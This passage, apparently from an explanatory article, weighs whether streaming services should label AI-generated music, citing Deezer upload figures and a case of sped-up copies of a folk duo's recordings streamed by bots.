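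Some people object to labels in principle, because services don't put warnings on music made with synthesizers, autotune or drum machines. The objection is persuasive when a producer uses AI to clean up a noisy recording. It is less persuasive when an AI singer has a name, a photograph and a biography, because these can lead listeners to believe the singer is a real person, which a drum machine doesn't do.

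Compulsory declarations could also mislead listeners if nobody checks them, because people who are used to labels may assume that a song without one was made by humans. In April 2026 Deezer received about 75,000 AI tracks and 95,000 others a day. If uploaders had declared only half of the AI tracks and nobody had checked, about 28% of the unlabelled tracks would have been AI-generated.

AI labels would do little about some other frauds. Owen Lyman-Schmidt of the folk duo Makeshift Hammer discovered that someone had slightly sped up or slowed down the duo's recordings and released them under another name, Smithsonian Magazine reports. The copies had thousands more streams than the originals, which he attributed to bots. Those tracks would not have qualified for an AI label, because human musicians had played them.
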